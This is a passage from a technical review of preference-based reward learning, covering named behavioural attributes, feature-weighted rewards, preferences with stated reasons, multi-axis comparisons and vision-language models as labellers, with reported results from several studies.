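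The comparison learner used 85 labels, at least twelve times the minimum. The user cared only about step size and softness, but the learner had to find these two axes among all the ways a walk can vary, which probably took most of the labels. Specifying the snake's three attributes takes only 7 to 10 bits, yet 500 labels were not enough in 95% of trials.

The number of labels needed to find the axes grows with the precision required, however. Guan and colleagues repeated the test with a tolerance that divided each attribute into five to ten times as many levels, which adds only 4.6 to 6.6 bits for two attributes. On the walker, the global method's average rose from 3.8 to 7.3 rounds, and its success rate fell to 70%. The comparison learner's average rose from 85 to 288 labels, and its success rate fell to 35%. A rough reward function may be enough to hit a broad target, but greater precision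 requires a more accurate one, and comparisons improve accuracy slowly.

### What the maker pays beforehand

The few rounds per user don't include the work of teaching the attributes. To learn two attributes at once, the global method needed about 200 labelled clips and the orderings among them, and the local method needed about 200 edited pairs. Guan and colleagues call this number reasonable, and the maker does this work only once.

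But ordering clips takes more effort than the figure of 200 suggests. There are $200!$ possible orders, and $\log_2 200! \approx 1{,}245$, so someone who sorted 200 clips by comparing pairs would need about 1,250 answers per attribute, or 2,500 for two. On the walker, the attribute method saves about 81 of the 85 labels each user would otherwise give, so it would take 31 users to save 2,500 answers. At 162 labels per user, as in the lane-change test, it would take 16. A manufacturer with thousands of customers would easily save more answers than the sorting required, but a researcher training a single robot would do better to compare clips directly.

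A complete ordering may be unnecessary. *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) learned two attributes of a hopping robot, speed and jump height, from different numbers of scripted labels. Its score for how well the robot matched a requested attribute strength was 0.628 with 10,000 labels, 0.621 with 2,000 and 0.526 with 500. Learning the attributes therefore still took between several hundred and a few thousand labels.

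In Guan and colleagues' test, a program gave all of those answers. It ordered the walks by softness, using the robot's speed and the speed at which its feet landed. Somebody could therefore have written the attributes in the test as formulas, and Watanabe and colleagues used a similar measure, foot contact speed, in a handwritten reward for quiet walking. The program also played the user, so this simulated user always knew the target exactly and never misjudged a clip.

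The recordings also came from hard-coded motions or from agents trained with sophisticated hand-written rewards, so they already contained the parts of a good walk that are hard to put into words. The experiment shows that a few words can select among competent gaits, but not that they can produce one.

### An attribute with a name but no definition

Dong and colleagues provide some of the missing human evidence. They hired crowdworkers to watch pairs of clips and say, for each attribute, which clip showed more of it. For a two-legged walker, the attributes were speed, torso height, stride length, a preference for the left or right leg, and "humanness". Nobody has a formula for humanness, and Dong and colleagues say only human intuition can judge it, but people can still say which of two walks looks more human.

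Comparisons can thus teach a model a quality that people recognise but have not put into words. Once the quality has a name, later users can ask for more or less of it, as with the humanness that the crowdworkers recognised. This weakens the contrast between naming a goal and recognising it.

Dong and colleagues also changed how the robot acts on a request. They object that Guan and colleagues' method needs further training whenever a user wants something new, and that it represents each attribute as a reward for single steps, although many attributes depend on the whole movement. Their system uses a diffusion model, a network that generates trajectories by gradually removing noise from random numbers. This model proposes several trajectories with the requested attribute strengths, and the attribute model picks the closest match. The robot carries out the first step and plans again, so a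 user can change the request at any time without retraining, but planning is slow.

To check the results, 424 people watched sets of three videos in which the robot aimed for a low, medium and high strength of one attribute, and ranked the videos by that strength. Guessing would give the correct order 17% of the time.

| Robot | Correct order, attributes learned from scripted labels | Correct order, attributes learned from human labels |
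|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 85% | 95% |
| Walker | 70% | 94% |
| Humanoid | 66% | 66% |

Viewers got the order of humanness right 93% of the time with the walker and 73% with the humanoid. The figures for an improved version of the attribute-based reward were 64% and 0%. Human labels were at least as good as scripted ones for every robot, probably because a script's definition of an attribute can differ from what viewers see.

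These viewers judged whether the robot had done what the researchers asked for. Nobody measured whether ordinary owners could use the attributes to reach a gait they liked, or how many rounds that would take.

### Stating the features and comparing to set the weights

Naming the quantities that matter doesn't settle how much each one matters. In *Residual Reward Models*, a language model wrote a reward for a walking robot from a short description and a few hints in code. It correctly chose forward speed, uprightness and torso height. But its formula penalised the robot for walking faster than 1 metre per second or standing taller than 1.2 metres, although neither is a mistake in this task.

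One solution is to state the features in words and learn their weights from comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, do this without running the agent at all. Their method, called EARS, has two stages:

1. Two language models, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a small set of measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be the share of people in a critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. They write each feature as a short program and estimate its range.
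2. The algorithm draws random totals for the features and treats each set of totals as an imagined trajectory. A labeller might have to choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under lighter rules. The two options differ in at most two features, and the algorithm picks pairs whose answers it cannot yet predict. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the answers.

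Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared this with asking a language model to write the reward function directly from a very detailed description of the goal. Another language model wrote that description after seeing the true formula, so it was probably more specific than anything a person would produce. The table shows how well each reward function ranked 500 real trajectories, measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true reward. The last column shows the results when EARS skipped the first stage and used the simulator's raw measurements as features.

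| Goal | Detailed description only | Named features, 2,000 labels | Raw measurements, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown rules, with a penalty for tightening them when infections are low | −0.14 | 0.73 | −0.42 |
| Lockdown rules, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.94 | −0.05 |
| Insulin doses, mainly to limit health risks | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Insulin doses, mainly to limit cost and the risk of death | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

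With the same number of labels, named features did far better than raw measurements. There were far more raw measurements, and the algorithm wasted queries on the many irrelevant ones. This supports Guan and colleagues' argument that a learner shouldn't have to discover what matters from preferences alone. The labels were also essential, since a description in words alone often led to a reward function that ranked trajectories badly. The description worked best for simple goals. When the goal was just a high average speed in traffic, it scored a perfect 1.00, against 0.90 for EARS.

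All these goals were formulas, and the true reward function supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't test tacit goals or human judgement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can sensibly compare imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible. A more basic problem for a robot dog is that its owner may recognise a natural walk in a clip, but not in a list of totals for speed, noise and torso height.

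### Telling people which feature is in question

With named features, a robot can also tell people what it is unsure about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people can't attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug may keep the mug well clear of a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person. An earlier method can detect from such demonstrations which features the teacher neglected.

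Merker and colleagues use this knowledge to set the robot's beliefs before the first comparison. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimate for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects have a weight near zero. It then chooses the comparisons that would tell it most, which mainly concern the neglected features. It also names these features and asks the person to concentrate on them. The Bradley-Terry model includes this attention as a factor $\beta_l$ for each feature $l$:

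$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_l \beta_l w_l (\Phi_l(A) - \Phi_l(B))}}.$$

Here $w_l$ is the feature's weight and $\Phi_l$ is its total over a trajectory. A factor of zero means the person ignores the feature. If the robot asks only about distance from the person, it sets the factors for all other features to zero, so a preference for one clip doesn't change the robot's estimate of how much the laptop matters.

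Twelve people each made ten comparisons per task in a simulated version of the mug task. The better starting beliefs and the explanations each led to a significantly better reward function, and the explanations helped more when combined with the better starting beliefs. People found the questions easier with an explanation and reported less effort. But they did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings showed no clear preference for explanations.

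The reason may be how the features trade off. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. In simulations where the robot was unsure about just one feature, explanations helped for the first few queries, but performance then declined because the answers didn't indicate how to weigh that feature against the others. People can name the parts of a goal and still need to compare complete clips to show how to balance them.

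The participants knew the four objectives before they started, and the researchers measured success against their own reward function. Ten comparisons therefore helped convey an assigned goal with four known features, which is much easier than conveying a personal taste.

### Named concepts in text

Reward models for language models can have the same structure. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, describe an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by ten concepts, including correctness, coherence, verbosity and safety. The reward is

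$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x, y),$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the answer and $w_k$ is its importance for that prompt. The weights can vary, so brevity might count for more in a greeting than in a proof. Besides the usual preference labels, the model learns from labels that say, for example, which of two answers is more coherent.

To reduce labelling, Laguna and colleagues request only the concept labels they expect to be most informative, rather than all ten for every pair. An AI model supplied these labels. The reward model learned the concepts faster than it did with random requests, but it predicted which answer was better about as accurately. In this experiment, the concepts made the reward model easier to inspect but did not reduce the number of preference labels it needed.

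Other researchers have used named features to find out what people prefer in text. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons using 24 features, which the researchers chose from a language model's suggestions. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) predicts preferences from a weighted sum of 50 features that an algorithm found. In conversations with an AI assistant, the largest positive weights were for educational content and for clear, distinct sections. In a second set of preference data, the largest positive weight was for conveying surprise.

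These features describe what people tend to choose, but following them isn't a reliable way to write good prose. A writer could put educational content under clear headings and still produce something nobody wants to read. The weights also differ between the two datasets, so even a long list of features doesn't define good writing in general.

### Naming kinds of behaviour

Words have another advantage when a robot has to learn several kinds of behaviour. An owner may want the robot dog to walk, trot, sit and climb stairs. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) propose that people label each clip with the name of the behaviour it shows, or mark it as irrelevant.

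They argue that the advantage over comparisons grows with the number of behaviours. Let $n$ be the number of relevant kinds, all equally common, and let $p$ be the share of irrelevant clips. A name is informative whenever the clip is relevant, which has probability $1 - p$ regardless of $n$. To use comparisons, the algorithm first picks one kind of behaviour and then asks which of two random clips is better for it. Hussonnois and colleagues count this as informative if the first clip shows that behaviour and the second doesn't. The probability is

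$$\frac{1 - p}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1 - p}{n}\right).$$

If half of the clips are irrelevant, a name is informative 50% of the time, while a comparison is informative 11% of the time with four kinds of behaviour and 3% with sixteen. Also counting pairs in the reverse order would double the comparison figures, but they would still shrink as the number of kinds, $n$, grows.

The argument assumes that clips are drawn at random. An algorithm that could already predict which clips show a trot would select those clips for labeling, and the gap would narrow. The calculation also treats a comparison between two trots as uninformative, but an owner needs such comparisons to show which kind of trot they prefer. Named concepts can distinguish a trot from a walk, but choosing among trots still takes comparisons or finer attributes.

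Hussonnois and colleagues tested the two kinds of feedback with an agent moving around a circular room, where each behaviour meant travelling to a particular sector. With names, the agent covered up to sixteen sectors fairly evenly, but with comparisons its coverage became much worse from four sectors onwards. A script provided the labels, but the researchers also gave 400 themselves for the four-sector version, in about 20 minutes. They disagreed with the script on 30% of the labels, mainly because they accepted paths that ended just outside a sector. The agent still learned similar behaviour from their labels.

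### Goals outside the list

Any method based on named concepts can fail when a user wants something that nobody has named. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) points out that a reward with weighted features works if the right features are available, but assumes that someone specified them before deployment. If the only features are softness and step size, an owner who wants a slightly bouncy walk may not get it by adjusting them. An ordinary reward model could learn bounciness from comparisons if some of the clips show it.

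Guan and colleagues looked for attributes automatically, using a neural network that compresses recordings into a few numbers. The network grouped clips that looked alike, but it missed subtle differences and did not order the clips meaningfully. They concluded that people have to supply labels for the attributes.

Automatic discovery has since become more practical for text. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), an algorithm finds recurring differences between pairs of answers. For each difference, a language model reads the five clearest examples and proposes a description, such as giving a substantive reply instead of a brief refusal. A smaller model then applies the description to 100 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results are clearly better than chance. A similar procedure for robots would have to describe differences between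 movements, and the differences that matter most to an owner may be the hardest to describe.

Without such a procedure, someone has to teach each new attribute from ordered clips. Guan and colleagues expect the maker to do this usually, and the user only when the concept is new. An owner with an unusual taste, such as for bounciness, would then have to label clips for that attribute first. This could easily take more answers than the 85 comparisons that were enough to teach the walker a step size and a softness.

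## What is gained when people also say why they prefer a trajectory?

A robot needs many labelled clips to learn a new attribute, such as bounciness, before anyone can use the word with it. People can instead keep comparing clips and give a reason for each choice. An owner who picks a clip "because it's quieter" may still be reacting to things they can't put into words, but the reason helps the algorithm interpret the choice.

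In the worked gradient example, the owner's choice of the softer walk also cut the weight on distance, from 1 to 0.870 in two steps. If the owner says the footfalls were the reason, the algorithm can leave distance out of both the prediction and the update. Three steps of the same size then move the weights from (1, 0) to (1, −0.36), which leaves the weight on distance unchanged and gives the softer walk the higher summed reward, 1.64 against 1.56.

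A preference between two trajectories carries up to one bit of information, and choosing one of eight possible reasons for it can add up to three more. A reason adds nothing if the algorithm could have predicted it, and the same is true of a preference.

### From lists of features to free text

Researchers had already combined comparisons with questions about features in 2018. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) went further and had people mark which features matter for the task, then say which of two items has the better value on each. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) uses a comment in a person's own words to find the parts of a trajectory that match features on a prepared list, and the reward model also trains on these highlights. A comment about a stumble can then apply to the few steps where it happened instead of all 200.

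Both methods need someone to list the features beforehand. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers had demonstrated feature-level preferences only in limited settings, such as problems with a single decision and a linear reward. In 2026, researchers tried several methods for using reasons with neural networks and longer tasks.

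### Getting a reason into the loss

The simplest approach is to train the reward model to predict the reason as well as the preference. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, with a simulated off-road robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People answered 350 queries and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". One network processes the clips, with one output for the reward and another for the reasons, and the loss is the sum of both errors. The researchers then added the learned reward to a hand-written task reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

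They also tried penalizing large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps, which requires nothing from labelers. Three annotators compared the resulting trajectories without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Blind preference, weight 0.1 | Blind preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
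| Preferences and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Preferences and penalty | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| All three | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Adding reasons helped a great deal compared with preferences alone, but a penalty on large weights helped at least as much. Once the penalty was in place, adding reasons brought no consistent benefit. Christiano and colleagues had already used such a penalty in 2017, so a baseline without one is weak.

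One possible explanation is that a network can predict the reason correctly and still base the reward on something else. Hwang and colleagues designed their loss to prevent this. In their example, a robot arm must pick up a large box. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, the reward model can fit all the labels using colour. It then assigns a higher reward to picking up the wrong box when the colours are swapped, an error called reward misidentification.

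In their method, a network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$, added up over its steps. A language model, which stays fixed, turns the task description into a list $\theta$ and the reason into a list $\psi$, both of the same length. The reward of the trajectory is $\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

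$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

This also splits the reward into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel \cdot \theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp \cdot \theta$. The main part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy, but the Bradley-Terry prediction uses only $r_\parallel$. A second part penalises any difference in the remainder:

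$$\big(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\big)^2.$$

A third part stops $r_\parallel$ from taking over the whole reward.

Suppose the lists have only two numbers, the reason "the box is larger" is $\psi = (1, 0)$, and the task is $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$. If clip $A$ is $(2, 3)$ and clip $B$ is $(1, 1)$, their rewards are 3.4 and 1.4. The ordinary model gives $A$ an 88% chance of being preferred, so training on this pair changes it little. But size accounts for only 0.8 of the 2.0 difference in reward, and that alone gives $A$ a 69% chance. The other 1.2 comes from something else, perhaps colour, and incurs a penalty of 1.44. Training therefore increases the difference due to size and reduces the rest.

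Since $r_\parallel$ is proportional to $\psi \cdot \theta$, a reason has no effect if the language model's representation of it is orthogonal to its representation of the task. This was unlikely in the box experiments because the task description already mentioned the larger cube.

A script supplied all the preferences and reasons for a simulated arm with two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and blue in the placing task. Both reward models learned the two tasks together. The table shows how often each model ranked new pairs correctly with the colours swapped.

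| Labels per task | Picking, preferences only | Picking, with reasons | Placing, preferences only | Placing, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| 500 | 63% | 82% | 76% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 69% | 91% | 77% | 92% |

Two hundred labels with reasons were better than 2,000 without for picking, and about as good as 500 without for placing. Learning to score the reason as a separate task, much as Nayak and colleagues did, raised picking accuracy only from 60% to 62% with 1,000 labels. Removing the penalty that discourages the reward model from using anything outside the stated reason reduced average accuracy from 87% to 73%. Most of the benefit therefore came from this penalty.

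The gain was largest with camera images, where colour is hard to ignore. After the swap, the model trained without reasons ranked only 17% of picking pairs correctly, far below chance, because it had learned to rely on the colour red. The model trained with reasons ranked 71% correctly, and 96% when it was trained on four tasks together.

However, the script gave the same reason for every pair, that the cube was larger, which an engineer could have specified once. A second, more realistic experiment drew reasons from a list of 15 phrases, such as "lifts puck cleanly", and favored those that accounted for more of the difference in reward. After 6,000 comparisons on three tasks, the reward model ranked 66% of pairs correctly on a fourth, unseen task, compared with 55% without reasons. Reasons made no meaningful difference on the three training tasks.

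### Reasons that make a preference count for more

A reason can also show how serious a difference is. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) use reasons this way in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. Their agent drives a simulated racing car and has to stay off the grass. It doesn't practise on the track, to avoid accidents during training. Instead, the researchers recorded 600 episodes of their own driving and used them to train a world model, a neural network that predicts the next image from the current one and the driver's action. A person then drives inside this world model for about five minutes, making mistakes on purpose, and compares pairs of clips from those drives.

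For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it automatically gets a preference label of 1. If both are safe, the person says which is better, and that clip gets a label of 0.75. Pairs that are equally good or both unsafe get 0.5. The reward model trains on these labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the preferred clip's summed reward is about 1.1 higher than the other's, while with a label of 1, a wider gap always lowers the loss.

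Kazantzidis and colleagues present it as a theorem that such labels make the reward model prioritise safety. They argue that when the model predicts 50% for a pair, a label of 1 produces twice as large an update as a label of 0.75. That explains the tendency but doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. The label also doesn't show what was unsafe, so the reward model still has to infer from the clips that grass was the problem, whereas the method of Hwang and colleagues uses the content of the reason.

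With 500 queries, mostly answered by one person, the car trained on both preferences and reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than with preferences alone. It slowed down for bends and covered less ground. Its score was significantly lower than with preferences that allowed ties, but not significantly lower than with preferences that didn't. Each agent drove only ten test episodes.

In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the person named the most serious problem in each pair. When the label for potholes was lowered from 1 to 0.95, the car almost stayed off the grass but hit more potholes. These settings can interact. When the researchers lowered the label for collisions, the car also hit more potholes, because other cars pushed it into them.

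### A separate comparison for each axis

One clip is often better than another in some ways and worse in others. In a toast-serving task, a robot arm might pick up the toast with its gripper in one clip, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in the other. An overall preference between these clips is hard to give and hard to interpret. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for several preferences per pair in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. An annotator watches two complete recordings, names axes such as speed or hygiene, and says which recording is better on each.

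As in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, a single network learns all the axes through the Bradley-Terry model, with the name of the axis as an input. The loss for a pair sums the cross-entropy over the axes the annotator used. On the real robot, the reward model starts from a pretrained network for images and text that already represents "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same thing, so it can learn from both labels without anyone merging them. The model scores each moment together with all the earlier images, so that the score reflects how an action fits into what came before, and then adds up these scores.

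Torne and colleagues score every recording on a chosen set of axes instead of combining the axes into one reward. They train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with the scores as part of its instructions. To get good behaviour, a user then requests high scores, such as a speed 1.2 standard deviations above average.

The table compares success rates on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method and task. The brackets show the number of pairs of recordings.

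| Task | Several axes | One overall preference, same pairs | One overall preference, more pairs | Imitating successful recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% (325) | 64% | 77% (1,625) | 65% |
| Serving toast | 70% (295) | 0% | 10% (1,492) | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% (239) | 25% | 30% (1,336) | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a requested bowl | 81% (250) | 43% | 19% (800) | 29% |

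On average, separate axes beat imitation by 38 percentage points and beat overall preferences on the larger sets of pairs by 41. The bowl task inflates this advantage, because a single scale from worse to better can't represent three different targets. Without that task, the lead over overall preferences is still 34 points. But in a simulated task of putting two objects into containers, the success rates were 84% and 79% with equal numbers of labels, a difference well within the margin of error.

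Separate axes also let the policy combine qualities that never occurred together in the recordings. In one simulation, the recordings included fast placements of a nut on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When the user asked for a fast placement on the right peg, the policy took about a third less time than one trained on overall preferences.

Annotators wrote their own axes only in the toast task, and the researchers chose the axes for the other three. The toast annotators used 41 labels, which fell into six topics. The most common was plating quality, followed by hygiene and speed. Speed is easy to measure. Few people could write a formula for good plating, but people can still name and compare it, as they can the "humanness" of a walk.

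### When the robot names the feature

The robot can also tell people which feature to consider. Merker and colleagues' robot identifies the features its teacher neglected in earlier demonstrations and asks people to concentrate on those. In simulations with a scripted teacher, Merker and colleagues compared its choice of queries with that of standard active learning, which starts from everything the demonstrations seemed to show. They scored each method by the true reward of the trajectories that its learned reward function ranked highest.

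The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries, in a task where the arm carried a utensil past a stove and a person. The demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed. Averaged over 20 combinations of tasks and neglected features, the gain was 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. These gains came from better starting beliefs alone, without any explanation to the teacher.

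In the test with 12 people, naming the feature helped about as much as the better starting beliefs did. It also reduced people's reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. A single sentence before a set of queries can therefore provide some of the benefit of a more complicated algorithm, and it takes almost no time.

The method depends on the robot correctly identifying which features the demonstrations neglected. If it mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards what it had learned and needs several queries to recover. By contrast, when the demonstrations in a kitchen test neglected the distance to a cat, standard active learning couldn't correct this in ten queries, and the arm carried a knife much closer to the cat.

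### What a reason costs in minutes

A label with a reason takes longer to give, so comparing only the number of labels exaggerates how much time the reasons save. Kazantzidis and colleagues timed the answers in their driving tasks. The total time is the time per query multiplied by the number of queries.

| Question | Time per query | Queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which clip is better? | 7.1 s | 500 | 59 min |
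| The same, with "equal" allowed | 7.4 s | 500 | 62 min |
| Is each clip safe, and which is better? | 7.9 s | 500 | 66 min |
| The same, naming grass or potholes | 8.7 s | 1,000 | 144 min |
| The same, naming grass, potholes or cars | 9.1 s | 1,500 | 227 min |

In the basic driving task, the safety questions added 11% to the time. They added little because watching the clips took most of the time, and an unsafe clip made the last question unnecessary. The totals in the last two rows are larger mainly because the task was harder and needed more queries.

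The number of queries is also a poor measure of how long a person has to wait. An older method that Kazantzidis and colleagues tested took more than three minutes to generate each informative clip, so the person waited about four hours with its best version. Five minutes of driving in the world model replaced that wait.

Torne and colleagues found that each label took a little over half as long when annotators judged several axes together, because they watched the recordings only once. With about five axes, each pair still took roughly 2.7 times as long as a single overall preference, so the 295 pairs of toast recordings took about as long as 800 ordinary comparisons. The competing method used 1,492 ordinary comparisons, which took almost twice as long, and succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 70% for the method that used several axes.

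Writing a reason takes longer than ticking a box, but the reasons in Hwang and colleagues' experiments were scripted, so they took no time to write. For picking, 200 answers with reasons did better than 2,000 without. If an ordinary comparison takes 4 seconds, a person could spend up to 36 seconds on each reason and still save time. For placing, 200 answers with reasons did about as well as 500 without, so the limit is about 6 seconds.

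People may not need to explain every answer. When only a quarter of the pairs had a reason, accuracy on picking after the colour swap was 78%, compared with 82% when every pair had one and 54% for a model trained on picking preferences alone. Accuracy on placing stayed at 94%. This result is less surprising when every reason is the same, and it may not hold when reasons vary. Hwang and colleagues suggest asking for a reason only when it is likely to be informative, but they haven't tested this.

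### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

People don't always know why they chose something. An owner might say they preferred a robot dog's walk because it looked softer, when they actually chose it because the dog leaned less. A method that relies on the stated reason would then reward the wrong feature, while a reward model trained only on the comparisons might have found the right one.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) provide some evidence on this in *From Weights to Words*, although from choices between texts rather than movements. They asked 450 people to judge moral dilemmas and 449 to choose films, each making 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw what an algorithm had inferred from it, for example that they loved emotional depth, and could keep or delete each inference. Others could adjust the strength of each inference. The researchers then tested how well the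 resulting models predicted held-out choices.

| Feedback on the inferences | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adjust the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

For films, letting people keep or delete inferences didn't improve the predictions. Yet people clearly preferred the summary of their taste that included this feedback, by a wider margin than with the dilemmas, where the feedback did help. A person's agreement with a description is therefore weak evidence that it explains their choices. The feedback became less useful as people made more choices, so it may still be worthwhile when labels are scarce. An algorithm proposed the reasons that participants reacted to, and reasons they came up with themselves might be better or worse.

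Hwang and colleagues' results show what happens when a reason is true but incomplete, though they did not test wrong reasons. Their penalty on the remainder treats everything the person didn't mention as irrelevant. Their looser version allows other differences as long as the stated reason accounts for a larger one. In a test where clips differed in many ways and the background colour was misleading, the strict version ranked 71% and 76% of pairs correctly on two pushing tasks, and the looser version ranked 79% and 90% correctly. With cubes that differed only in size and colour, the strict version was usually better. An owner comparing two walks is in a situation like the first test, since walks differ in many ways and people rarely mention them all.

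Wrong reasons can do serious damage when they concern unsafe clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly changed 60% of the answers on pairs where both clips were safe. Their agent's score fell only a little and it stayed off the grass, because these answers could move a label only between 0.25 and 0.75. Agents trained on ordinary preferences got much worse. When the errors affected pairs with an unsafe clip, the agent tolerated an error rate of about 10% but failed above 15%. A second person labelled the same clips and disagreed with the first on 2% of the answers about unsafe clips and 23% of the others, excluding queries that either had skipped. These two people, who both knew the rules well, therefore agreed more often on the answers where errors do the most damage.

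Merker and colleagues' method has a related weakness, because it assumes that people consider only the feature the robot names. If the robot asks about the laptop and someone prefers a clip because the mug stays upright, the robot still attributes the choice to the laptop.

The questions that Torne and colleagues ask are less exposed to this problem than "Why did you prefer it?", because they are about the recordings rather than the person. Someone else can check the answer to "Which recording is faster?", and the safety questions in the driving task are also about the clips. But knowing that one walk is quieter and another quicker doesn't tell us whether the owner cares more about noise or speed. Torne and colleagues leave that decision to whoever sets the target scores, and they haven't yet found a way to choose those scores automatically.

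## Can an AI model give the labels instead of a person?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and returns text, so it can answer a query in place of a person. A person describes the goal once in writing, and the model then compares as many pairs of clips as training needs. However, the reward function then depends on what the model can recognise in the clips and on how completely the person described the goal.

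### From a written goal to a preference label

Language models had already compared texts, and even text descriptions of game states. For robots, the approach began with *RL-VLM-F*, in which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a vision-language model compare images. It works as follows:

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm stores an image of each step.
2. The algorithm draws two of these images at random and sends them to the labelling model with the goal, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole".
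3. The labelling model describes how well each image meets the goal and compares the two.
4. In a second call, the model receives its own comparison and returns 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if it finds no difference. The algorithm discards the pairs marked −1.

The label then enters the usual cross-entropy loss. Each segment here is a single image, so the loss uses the reward of one state instead of a clip's summed reward. The rest of the method is the same as in *PEBBLE*. Only the sentence stating the goal changes from task to task. Asking for the label in a single call gave worse results on three of four tasks.

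Wang and colleagues tested seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and carrying a glass of water. Agents trained on the AI model's labels did at least as well as agents trained on labels from the true reward on every task except folding the cloth. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the benchmark's hand-written reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary.

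They also asked the model to score single images from 0 to 1, and this did worse on every task. On the drawer task, most scores were 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. Comparing seems easier than scoring for these models too, though this may depend on the scale. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that absolute ratings made better use of a model than comparisons did.

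In the robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues made the arm transparent in the images to focus the model on the object. The labels could therefore reflect the cube's position but not the arm's movement.

### The time per label

The labelling model is no faster than a person. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) needed about 10 hours for 10,000 comparisons, or 3.6 seconds each. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report about 5 seconds per call to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The contractors in 2017 took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. But no person has to spend the time when a model labels, so budgets can grow. The usual budget for *RL-VLM-F* is 20,000 queries, which would take 28 hours at 5 seconds each if made one after another. The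 budget is that large partly because the queries compare single images. In 2017, too, the reward model learned less per label from single images than from clips.

### How often are the labels right?

In a simulator, the true reward determines the correct label, so researchers can count the model's mistakes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) both do this, as do Luu and colleagues. Random guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

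| Labelling model | Measured by | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Luu and colleagues | Sweeping 69%, drawer 70%, door 70%, sliding a plate 81% |
| Ovis2, 16 billion parameters | Müller and Kudenko | Drawer 48%, door 49%, window 55%, button 59% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Müller and Kudenko | Light switch 60%, stove burner 70%, microwave 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Li and colleagues | Football 54%, balancing a pole 54% |
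| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | Li and colleagues | Football 64%, balancing a pole 93% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | Li and colleagues | Football 70%, balancing a pole 99% |

The studies chose their pairs differently, which strongly affects the results. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rises as the two images differ more in progress. Li and colleagues found that most errors occurred on images that look alike. In the football task, the goal sometimes almost hides the ball, and the model may miss the ball, as a person might.

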